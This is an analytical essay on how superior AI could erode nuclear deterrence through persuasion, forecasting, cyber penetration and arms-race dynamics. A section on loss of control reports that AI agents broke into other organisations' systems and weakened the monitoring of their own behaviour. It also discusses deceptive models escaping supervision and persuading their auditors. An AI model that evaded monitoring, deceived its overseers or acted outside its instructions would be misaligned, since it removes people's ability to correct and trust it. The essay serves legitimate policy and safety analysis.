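A government will retaliate with nuclear weapons only if its leaders notice that an enemy has harmed them, know which enemy it was, and think that yielding would be worse than nuclear war. A state with much better AI might leave its rival's missiles alone and work on those judgements. *Cognitive dominance* means steering a rival's beliefs, decisions or networks so that it never chooses to retaliate. AI might help with this in three ways:

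- *Persuasion* changes what the rival's public or leaders want, so that they stop objecting to what the stronger state is doing.
- *Out-planning* means predicting the rival's choices well enough to gain ground through moves that never quite justify a nuclear threat.
- *Penetration* of civilian and government networks lets the stronger state read the rival's plans, feed it false information, or shut down services it needs. The networks that carry launch orders are a separate and better-protected target.

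A rival in this position could still retaliate but would not choose to. Strictly speaking, this is not a dominance-type advantage, which requires that the rival *cannot* do comparable harm. The steering would have to work every time, or last until the rival dismantled its own weapons.

### Persuading publics and leaders

AI can already be more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change of opinion with the change after a chat about a non-political subject.

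The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for the public | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
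| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones, and both persuaded them about equally well.

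In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour, so the results extend beyond survey answers.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the difference in donations had disappeared. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained after a month.

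Covert persuasion has been much less effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, randomly divided into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

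A 1-point shift could still decide a close election, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could keep trying to persuade them for years. But helping a friendlier government win would fall short of giving a foreign state control over it.

Outside experiments, persuasion also has to win people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, examined the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign found that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand voters texted. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated campaign advertising, yet the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. The polling error is weak evidence that the advertisements were ineffective, since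 polls miss for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without them. The low reply rate is stronger evidence of AI's limits, because AI does best in text conversation.

A state seeking cognitive dominance would probably have to deceive people as well as persuade them, because few honest arguments would convince a country to stop defending itself. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

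Deception can work about as well as honesty in a single conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. However, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so a manipulator would also have to keep corrections from the target.

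These experiments fall far short of showing that an AI could control a nuclear-armed government. The participants were mostly volunteers talking to strangers about subjects on which they could easily change their minds. A president deciding whether to retaliate would have advisers and intelligence reports, and would strongly distrust the other side's motives. The president could also slow the conversation down, which would remove the AI's main advantage.

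The AI systems that a rival's officials use for advice may be a more promising target. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for analysis and planning. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even when both sides of a dispute can use persuasive AI, the suppliers could still affect the outcome by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A state that supplied or secretly altered the systems used to prepare its rival's briefings could influence leaders who would never talk to a foreign chatbot. A government that relies on deterrence would therefore have good reason to build these systems itself.

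### Out-planning in diplomacy and war

Planning depends partly on predicting what other people will do, and AI has improved quickly at this. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But people still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

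Other results are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. On 20 August, a bot was also leading the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

If a state's AI only matches the best human forecasters, its rival could get most of the same benefit by hiring such forecasters. AI's larger advantage is in cost and speed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that a team of expert forecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI can answer almost any number of questions. But several companies sell AI forecasts, so the rival can buy them too.

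Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will mobilise its army if they blockade a port. These are harder than ordinary forecasts, such as whether the rival will mobilise this year. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters at conditional forecasting.

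A planner considering a blockade wants to know what it would cause. Even if past crises ended in war more often when one side mobilised, that would not show whether mobilising makes war more likely or less, because states tend to mobilise when war already looks likely. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Nobody can rerun a real nuclear crisis in this way, so a state would find it hard to check its AI's advice on the decisions that matter most.

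Forecasters, human and AI, have also consistently underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best of them gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Forecasts of AI progress have the worst record, and a planner would need one to predict when a rival's AI would catch up.

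Evidence from games suggests that AI can find strategies people overlook. *Diplomacy* is a board game in which players make and break alliances to conquer Europe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with two systems that Meta introduced in 2022. One of them, Diplodocus, played a version in which players cannot talk. Early in one game it moved into Austria's home territory, a move that experienced players would often treat as an act of war. Zijlstra thought Diplodocus had raised the standard of play, but he matched its results for a long time in one tournament.

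In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The models bluffed without being told to and reasoned about what the opponent believed. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. How well an AI system plans may therefore depend heavily on the kind of crisis.

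The most important result for dominance is that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model gave in, even when it was losing badly. If a rival's leaders took advice from systems like these, better planning by the stronger state might lead to war instead of a concession. It is unclear how far this applies to real governments, because language models playing a game do not risk real destruction. Human players might also have behaved differently, and stronger models have since replaced all three models.

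Even a planner with perfect information could not avoid the contests in risk-taking that Schelling described. A stronger state whose planner knew the exact chance of war would still have to accept that risk or back down.

### Penetrating civilian and government networks

A state that could read its rival's messages would know which demands the rival would resist and which it would eventually accept. A state that could alter those messages might make its own preparations look harmless. The possible superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list include a "fog of war machine" that would produce elaborate deceptions to hide a state's true intentions. A state could also use ordinary coercion, such as threatening to shut down the rival's electricity or banks.

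Security agencies' reports suggest that AI is making ordinary cyberattacks more common. In November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. In December, Newsweek reported, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

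These warnings are good evidence that AI makes familiar attacks easier, but much weaker evidence that a state could control what a rival government sees for months without being discovered. Governments with superior AI would be far more capable than the attackers the British agency described, but they would be attacking better-defended networks. They would also have to keep forged messages consistent with everything the rival learned from its satellites, diplomats and spies.

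Attempts to coerce nuclear powers by means short of war have a poor record. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the results of economic sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states were "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". Winter-Levy accepted that AI might create forms of competition that bypass nuclear weapons, but expected deterrence to keep limiting such competition as long as states could retaliate.

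This is an expert's summary, not a count of cases, and it probably misses some successes. If a government changed its policy because a foreign state had secretly misled it, neither side would be likely to announce it. The known cases also involved much weaker tools than a superintelligence would have. But they do show that nuclear-armed governments put up with a great deal of open pressure before giving way on interests they consider vital.

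### What happens when the rival notices

Cognitive dominance, unlike a successful disarming strike, leaves a rival with all its missiles. If the rival's leaders discover the operation, they can dismiss compromised advisers, disconnect the affected networks and threaten nuclear use the same day. The stronger state must therefore keep the operation secret or finish before the rival can react.

An operation is less likely to stay secret the longer it runs. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering it, the chance that it stays secret for five years is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. With a monthly chance of 1 per cent, it is about 55 per cent. The effects of persuasion fade within months, so the stronger state would have to keep renewing them, and each attempt would risk discovery. Secrecy also seems to reduce influence greatly, judging by the difference between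 the 1-point and 21-point shifts.

The rival's response would probably depend on what it found. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over propaganda, so a government that uncovered a persuasion campaign would probably block the chatbots, expel diplomats and warn the public. Warnings may work fairly well, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a modest effort made people more resistant to such persuasion. A government that discovered foreign control over its military briefings would have much more reason to see its survival as under attack, and its nuclear threats would be easier to believe.

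A fast operation does not need to stay secret for long, but it works only for limited aims. A state might confuse its rival's leaders for a few days, seize a disputed island, and leave them to decide whether to start a nuclear war over something they had already lost. They probably would not, but they would be on guard afterwards and would have much stronger reasons to fight if the next target were their own territory.

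A longer period of confusion would help the stronger state most if it used the time to disarm its rival. Cognitive dominance would then be preparation for a first strike, and the state would still have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Whether the holder controls its own AI

Plans for dominance through AI usually assume that the state controls the AI it has built. A nuclear bomb can explode by accident, or an officer can fire it without authorization, but it has no aims and cannot resist being dismantled. An AI system that makes its own plans might pursue something its owner never intended.

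Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every state. They regard getting current AI systems to follow instructions as a fairly well-defined technical problem. They think it would be much harder to steer a large population of AI systems that were rapidly improving one another, which is how many people expect superintelligence to arise. A state's methods of control might therefore fail just as it gained the lead it wanted.

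In 2026 AI companies and independent evaluators reported several cases in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, including by breaking into other organisations' computers and weakening the monitoring of their own behaviour. These cases are strong evidence that developers cannot yet rely on agents to stay within their instructions, although the agents were far from superintelligent and the reports do not establish that they had lasting aims of their own. Axios has also reported that leading companies have struggled to control their strongest models in internal tests.

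Loss of control is a particular danger for a state that seeks cognitive dominance, because an AI trained to mislead foreign officials, hide in networks and anticipate countermeasures could use the same methods to escape its operators' supervision. In Payne's game, models announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. The game allowed this, so they were not disobeying, but a state that relied on such a system would need to be sure that it deceived only opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

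Control can also fail because a system refuses harmful instructions. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues instructed it to. A government that wanted a system to lie on its behalf would have to remove such restraints, and could not easily tell what other behaviour it had changed.

People could supervise the AI by approving every message and intrusion, but this would slow the operation to human speed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI lost its whole advantage over trained debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. A state that did not trust its AI to act alone would give up much of the speed it needed to succeed before its rival noticed.

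## Judging a rival's strength in a world of two or more powers

Waltz thought that nuclear weapons and *bipolarity* had prevented a general war since 1945. In his view, nuclear weapons kept the peace through the six conditions. Bipolarity is an international system in which two states are far stronger than all the others. He argued that it kept the peace because two great powers misjudge each other less often than several do, and misjudgement causes wars.

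### Waltz's case for two powers

In older alliances the partners carried roughly equal burdens, so each state's safety depended on whether its allies kept their promises. The superpowers depended mainly on themselves. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending. The United States accounted for about 60 per cent of NATO's, and West Germany, the next largest spender, for 11.5 per cent. Waltz thought a government could estimate one rival's forces much more reliably than the strength and loyalty of a coalition.

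When there are only two powers, each also knows who threatens it. Among several powers, an enemy may become an ally, and each power may hope that another will deal with a danger.

Strengths are also easier to compare when there are only two powers. During the Cold War, both superpowers could see that neither could conquer the other quickly, so small shifts in the balance mattered little. Small shifts matter more among several powers, because each has a narrow margin of security, and it is less clear who should respond to them.

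Waltz did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to end bipolarity, because "nuclear forces do not add up". The quality of warheads, delivery systems and command networks matters more than the number of weapons, so several small arsenals do not make a large one. Building the best technology together would take closer collaboration than European states had ever managed. Governments would also refuse to share the decision to fire, since retaliation might destroy them all. A great power also needed a huge economy and strong conventional forces. Japan's economic output was close to the Soviet Union's, but it could not compete militarily.

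Waltz may have exaggerated how self-reliant the superpowers were. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, raises the possibility that the Soviet Union never had the resources to match the United States alone. He also thinks allies helped the Americans dominate space and the undersea competition, through sites such as Tromsø in Norway and Pine Gap in Australia.

### Whether AI strength is as easy to compare

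Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies do most AI research. A government that wants to lead in AI therefore relies on companies it does not own, and those companies rely on foreign suppliers such as ASML.

Countries can probably combine AI resources more effectively than warheads. Several countries could share data centres and train a model together without any of them risking destruction because of a partner's decision. A coalition of middle-sized states therefore has a better chance of catching up in AI than it had of matching a superpower's arsenal, although close collaboration would still face political obstacles. Some companies also release models that anyone can download, so powerful AI may reach states that nobody had counted as rivals.

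The biggest difference between judging a rival's nuclear strength and its AI strength is how much an error matters. Miscounting a rival's warheads hardly changes what a government will risk, but if AI systems were doing most AI research, misjudging a rival's position by six months could mean overlooking years' worth of progress.

The quality of a rival's algorithms is one of two things that determine AI strength but are hard to observe. If a rival found a training method that needed a tenth of the usual computing power, its data centres would look the same from outside but could do ten times as much training. An advance of this kind lowered the cost of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised Americans. The Modern War Institute article compares their surprise to the shock of Sputnik, the first satellite.

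It is also hard to judge how quickly a country will turn a technology into power. Long points out that in 1959, two years after Sputnik, few people would have believed that the United States would thoroughly dominate the military uses of space within 20 years, as it did. In the nuclear competition, the Soviet Union went from a small, vulnerable force in 1962 to rough parity in numbers by the end of the decade. A government that knew exactly how good its rival's best AI model was would still have to guess how well the rival's armed forces would use it.

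AI could therefore bring back the narrow margins that Waltz associated with a world of several powers, even if only two countries were competing.

### The 1949 test and the missing signal

Most American officials who estimated when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb were wrong. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in 1947 General Leslie Groves and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American bomb project, thought the Soviets were a decade away. Naval Intelligence put the earliest date at 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, one to four years sooner than analysts had expected, according to the History News Network.

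The United States detected the Soviet test within days. Northrup and Rock describe a filter paper, carried by a weather plane at 18,000 feet, that gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, well above the 50 that the Air Force treated as significant. The detection system had already raised 111 alerts, but this time laboratory analysis left no doubt. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, which apparently shocked the Soviet government because it did not know that the Americans could detect one.

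Iskander Rehman recounts in the Modern War Institute article that some senior American officials still "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that their nuclear monopoly had ended. They accepted it only after seeing other intelligence.

Rehman expects no equivalent of the filter paper for superintelligence. A nuclear explosion scatters radioactive material that almost nothing else produces, and the wind carries it across borders, but a computer program that has become much better at designing its successors leaves no such trace. Rehman thinks neither side is likely to know when the other has achieved superintelligence, and that people may recognise it only gradually, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. Even its owner might be unsure. If officials could doubt laboratory evidence of an explosion, they would find it much easier to doubt or exaggerate ambiguous reports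 about a rival's software.

### What a rival can see

Advanced AI needs a great deal of equipment that is hard to hide. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its construction, power lines and cooling plant long before it opens. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so sales records and smuggling investigations also give clues about how many a rival has. A government can therefore estimate the most computing power its rival could have.

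AI companies also sell their models, so a rival can test them. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's standards and testing practices are partly public because of its commercial origins. But companies may hold stronger models back, so testing the ones on sale reveals only the minimum a country can do.

Spies can supply some of the missing information about a rival's strength. The US government isolated the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to Moscow. AI companies are probably easier to infiltrate because they hire internationally and recruit one another's staff. But espionage may help one side more than the other. Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American bomb, while American analysts misjudged by years when the Soviet Union would have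 its own.

An earlier attempt to verify what a rival was not doing had mixed results. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. The difference between the American and Soviet positions could be summed up by the number of inspections allowed each year on the other side's territory. Instruments abroad could detect a large test but could not reliably tell a small underground one from an earthquake. The ban that the two governments signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

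Data centres are easier to detect than algorithms, just as large nuclear tests are easier to detect than small ones. Suppose an intelligence agency can estimate a rival's computing power to within a factor of two in either direction. If the rival's methods might be anywhere from equally efficient to ten times as efficient as those of the agency's own country, the estimate of the rival's effective research capacity covers a fortyfold range. The agency could use the visible evidence to rule out a secret superintelligence built by a country with few chips, but it would have much more trouble judging which of two countries with many chips was ahead.

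An error as large as the one in 1949 could be decisive. If a state needed two to five years to turn an AI lead into a disarming strike, as Pimpale estimates, a rival that noticed the lead one to four years late might have little time to respond. Such errors would also make it harder to decide when to threaten sabotage.

### The nuclear powers in late 2026

The nuclear competition was moving away from Waltz's two-power model before AI had any clear effect on it. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump let New START expire in February and turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. The American government wanted arms control to include China, but no negotiations with either country had begun by December.

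Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports growth from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620, along with some 320 new silos. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require adding roughly 75 to 95 a year, compared with about 47 a year since 2019. Even then, China would have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*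 (2026).

Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has always built its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders considered the main adversary, whereas many in Washington think China wants parity. By the 1980s the force could strike back at Soviet cities, and China stopped building. That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which became the main adversary after 2011. Zhang sees the new silos and missiles mainly as a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences, and expects further growth to depend heavily on what Washington builds.

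Zhang's explanation fits both the timing and the requirement that a retaliatory force survive an attack. It cannot establish how China will use the force, because missiles in silos could serve either retaliation or coercion. Waltz hoped that a clear contest between two powers would reduce this uncertainty about intentions.

France also changed course in March 2026, when President Macron ordered more warheads and said the country would stop publishing its total, as Flatoff (2026) reports in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) describes this as the first increase since 1992. European governments increasingly doubt that the United States would defend them. France and Britain now have a joint steering group on nuclear policy, but each keeps control of its own weapons, as Waltz would have expected. Together they have about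 515 warheads, fewer than China.

Britain no longer publishes its warhead total either, so rivals know less when they compare arsenals. That matters little for deterrence but more for a government trying to limit damage, because its attack might miss any warhead it hasn't counted.

In 2026, the United States and Russia still hold most of the world's nuclear warheads, while the United States and China lead in AI. Russia could therefore be far behind in the AI race and still be able to devastate the country that wins it.

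### How a third power changes the calculations

A country that disarms one of two nuclear rivals still has to deter the other. If the United States fired two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos, it would use 640, about two-fifths of the 1,550 deployed long-range warheads that New START allowed, and it would still have to attack China's submarines and mobile launchers. Russia would then face a weakened opponent. Missiles flying from American silos to China would also cross Russia, and Russian commanders would have minutes to decide whether Russia was the target.

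The attacker could try to disarm both rivals at once. If it had a 95 per cent chance of complete success against each, and the two outcomes were independent, its chance of disarming both would be about 90 per cent. In Tan's formula for when a first strike is worth the risk, with the same costs as before, the prize would have to be worth about 119 units instead of 63. The real threshold would be higher, since a larger attack costs more. Attacking one rival at a time would not help much, because the first attack would reveal the new capability, and the remaining rival would disperse its weapons or prepare to launch on warning.

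These difficulties make a disarming strike less attractive, but a third power also makes peacetime competition harder to stop. If each of three states wants as many warheads as the other two combined, they cannot all succeed. Waltz would answer that none of them needs so many. But SIPRI reports that some Americans are already calling for a larger deployed force in response to China.

A third nuclear power makes dominance harder for the leader of an AI race to achieve. A leader that could disarm China would not have a dominance-type advantage if Russia could still destroy the leader's cities. The leader would need to overcome every nuclear rival, including those with weak AI industries.

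A third power also makes a truce harder. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would have to watch for cheating by the other and for progress by Russia or a group of European states. The slower the leaders went, the easier it would be for others to catch up. This problem is manageable while only two or three countries can build the most advanced systems, but it would grow if cheaper methods let more countries compete.

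Rough equality between the leaders might be safer than a large lead. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, and pointed to nuclear history. The United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs, did so when no other country had them. But this is a single wartime case, and the United States did not use the bombs again in the four years before its monopoly ended. Mallaby's suggestion fits the broader argument that a state is safest when its rival cannot hope to win outright.

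### Bracken's second nuclear age

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that international security will become more dangerous over the next 15 years whatever policies the United States or anyone else adopts. He gives three structural reasons: AI is linking cyber, space and other new weapons, nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of competition, and advanced technology has spread to countries that once had little access to it. He expects these changes to reinforce one another.

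Bracken's main example is tracking mobile targets, including missiles and submarines. He compares it to the phone apps that American car insurers use to record speed, braking and location. An insurer can combine the data into a pattern of behaviour detailed enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken thinks AI can similarly combine data from phones, drones and sensors in space to follow military targets that nobody could reliably track before.

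Bracken's comparison with insured drivers shows how much AI can infer from ordinary data, but those drivers agree to carry the tracking device. A missile crew can leave its phones behind, and a submarine on patrol emits very little for anyone to collect. So the comparison applies better to leaders, aircraft and trucks than to the submarines that protect most American warheads.

Perry World House gives a less alarming account, arguing that military advantage usually comes from fitting a new technology into training, doctrine and routine, which armed forces do slowly. Governments would therefore have years, not months, in which agreements reached now could still be useful. Rehman likewise expects any decisive lead in finding or hiding weapons to be brief and hard to measure.

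Bracken agrees that advantages in technology do not last, because rivals copy them or find something better. He thinks this constant change is dangerous because nobody can be sure who is ahead. His argument therefore supports predicting more frequent scares and miscalculations much more than predicting that one state will dominate.

The danger may not be as inevitable as Bracken claims. Long treats technology and government choices as distinct influences on the nuclear order, and the events of 2026 suggest that the choices have mattered more so far. Governments let New START lapse, ordered the new warheads and stopped publishing their totals, and they could have done otherwise. AI may still leave them with fewer choices, especially if they come to believe that a rival is about to find their missiles.

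## Whether second place is tolerable

When a government expects a rival to pull ahead, whether it races or accepts second place depends largely on what it would lose by being behind. Several nuclear powers have lived with small arsenals for decades, but many advocates of racing for superintelligence expect the loser to be at the winner's mercy.

### Minimal deterrence

Minimal deterrence is the view that a small survivable nuclear force deters as well as a large one. Waltz wrote that "more is not better if less is enough," and he distinguished forces for fighting a war from forces for deterring one. Forces for fighting have to beat the enemy's, so any increase on one side gives the other a reason to respond. A deterrent force only has to threaten an attacker with more damage than the attacker would accept. Once a state has enough weapons to do that even after a first strike, it can ignore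 increases in its rival's force unless they threaten those weapons.

Waltz thought American officials had set the level of damage needed for deterrence absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two bombs might survive to fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. Bundy, who had called the loss of ten cities a disaster beyond history, also gave little weight to shifts in the nuclear balance. "The more it changes the more it's the same thing," he said in 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

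Britain, France and China put the idea into practice. Waltz wrote in 1981 that none of them showed any inclination to race, although all three were trying to deter the Soviet Union. President Giscard d'Estaing said that France fixed its forces at the level its deterrent needed, regardless of strategic developments elsewhere. They could stop at small forces because extra Soviet warheads did not make a British submarine at sea less able to hit Moscow. Britain and France together still have only about a twentieth as many warheads as the United States and Russia combined.

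The British and French cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the United States had also promised to defend both countries. China is a better test. It kept a small force for decades after it stopped building in the 1980s, and neither superpower attacked it.

### Why the superpowers kept building

One objection is that the United States and the Soviet Union did not stop building once they had enough weapons to deter each other. Even McNamara, who defined how much destruction was enough, also required some ability to limit damage to the United States, which meant some counterforce weapons, according to an interview in the archive of WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster. He did not change the military's established policy of aiming at military targets.

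The United States found second place hard to accept partly because it wanted its weapons to protect other countries as well as itself. A threat to start a nuclear war over West Berlin is easier to believe if the country making it expects to suffer less than its opponent. The National Interest's reviewer thinks that, while the United States was ahead, Kennedy might have seen a major nuclear attack as the least bad option in a confrontation over Berlin. Waltz noted that smaller nuclear powers do not have this problem, because they are protecting only themselves. Second place was therefore much easier to accept for a state with no distant allies to defend.

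Another reason is that a force large enough today may be too small later. If Zhang is right that China's new silos are mainly a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences, Chinese leaders still aimed to have enough weapons but concluded that improvements in American forces had raised the number they needed.

### A simple model of the choice to race

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Two states compete. First place is worth 1, second place is worth *s*, and racing lowers a state's payoff by *c*. Racing raises a state's chance of coming first from *q* to *p*.

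A state that races can expect *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* − *c*, and a state that holds back can expect *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. Subtracting the second from the first shows that a state gains by racing when

(*p* − *q*)(1 − *s*) > *c*

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, so each has an even chance of winning if both race or if neither does, and a state that races alone always wins. Racing then adds 0.5 to a state's chance of winning whatever its rival does. Suppose racing also reduces its payoff by *c* = 0.1. If second place is worth *s* = 0.9, the better odds are worth only 0.05, so the state holds back. If second place is worth 0.1, they are worth 0.45, so it races. The decision changes at *s* = 0.8.

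When second place is worth 0.1, each state does better by racing regardless of what the other does. But if both race, their chances of coming first stay even and each can expect 0.45, compared with 0.55 if neither raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing might also cause a catastrophe for both states, such as losing control of a superintelligent AI. Suppose each state that races adds *r* to the chance of such a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A state then gains by racing only if *r* is less than (*p* − *q*)(1 − *s*) − *c*, whether or not its rival races.

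| Value of second place (*s*) | Gain from racing, before its cost | Added risk of catastrophe a state would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | None; it holds back anyway |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Up to 15 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | Up to 35 percentage points |
| 0 | 0.50 | Up to 40 percentage points |

Two states that each accepted 30 percentage points of added risk would together run a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were worth −1 instead of 0, the figures in the last column would halve. The risk a government will accept in this model therefore depends on both the size of the disaster and the value of second place. A government that expects to lose everything by coming second will accept a very large risk.

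### Races that cut corners on safety

The illustration treats the risk of racing as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competitors choose it. Each of *n* teams has a random skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

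Success is worth 1 to the winner, second place to a successful rival is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. If every team knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by *e*, also capped at 1. The table applies these formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

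| Value of second place | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% |

Knowing where rivals stand makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More competitors usually make it more dangerous too. If five teams compete, second place is worth nothing and no team knows how skilled any team is, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, although few could have afforded to compete at the frontier.

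The exact percentages mean little, because each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once and all safety work slows it down. In reality, some safety work also makes AI more useful. But the model shows that rational teams can take large risks without wanting a disaster, and that making second place better reduces those risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led human participants to develop AI less safely, though a laboratory game is a weak guide to what governments would do.

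### Whether a larger catastrophe deters

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Two states compete to deploy AGI first, and the AI is safe with a probability *π* that rises with the time spent on safety research. The leader pays a cost *I* to deploy. If the AI is safe, the leader gets 1 − *S* of the prize *V* and the follower gets *S*. If it is not, each of them loses *D*. Setting the leader's expected payoff equal to the follower's gives the prize at which a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so:

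*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

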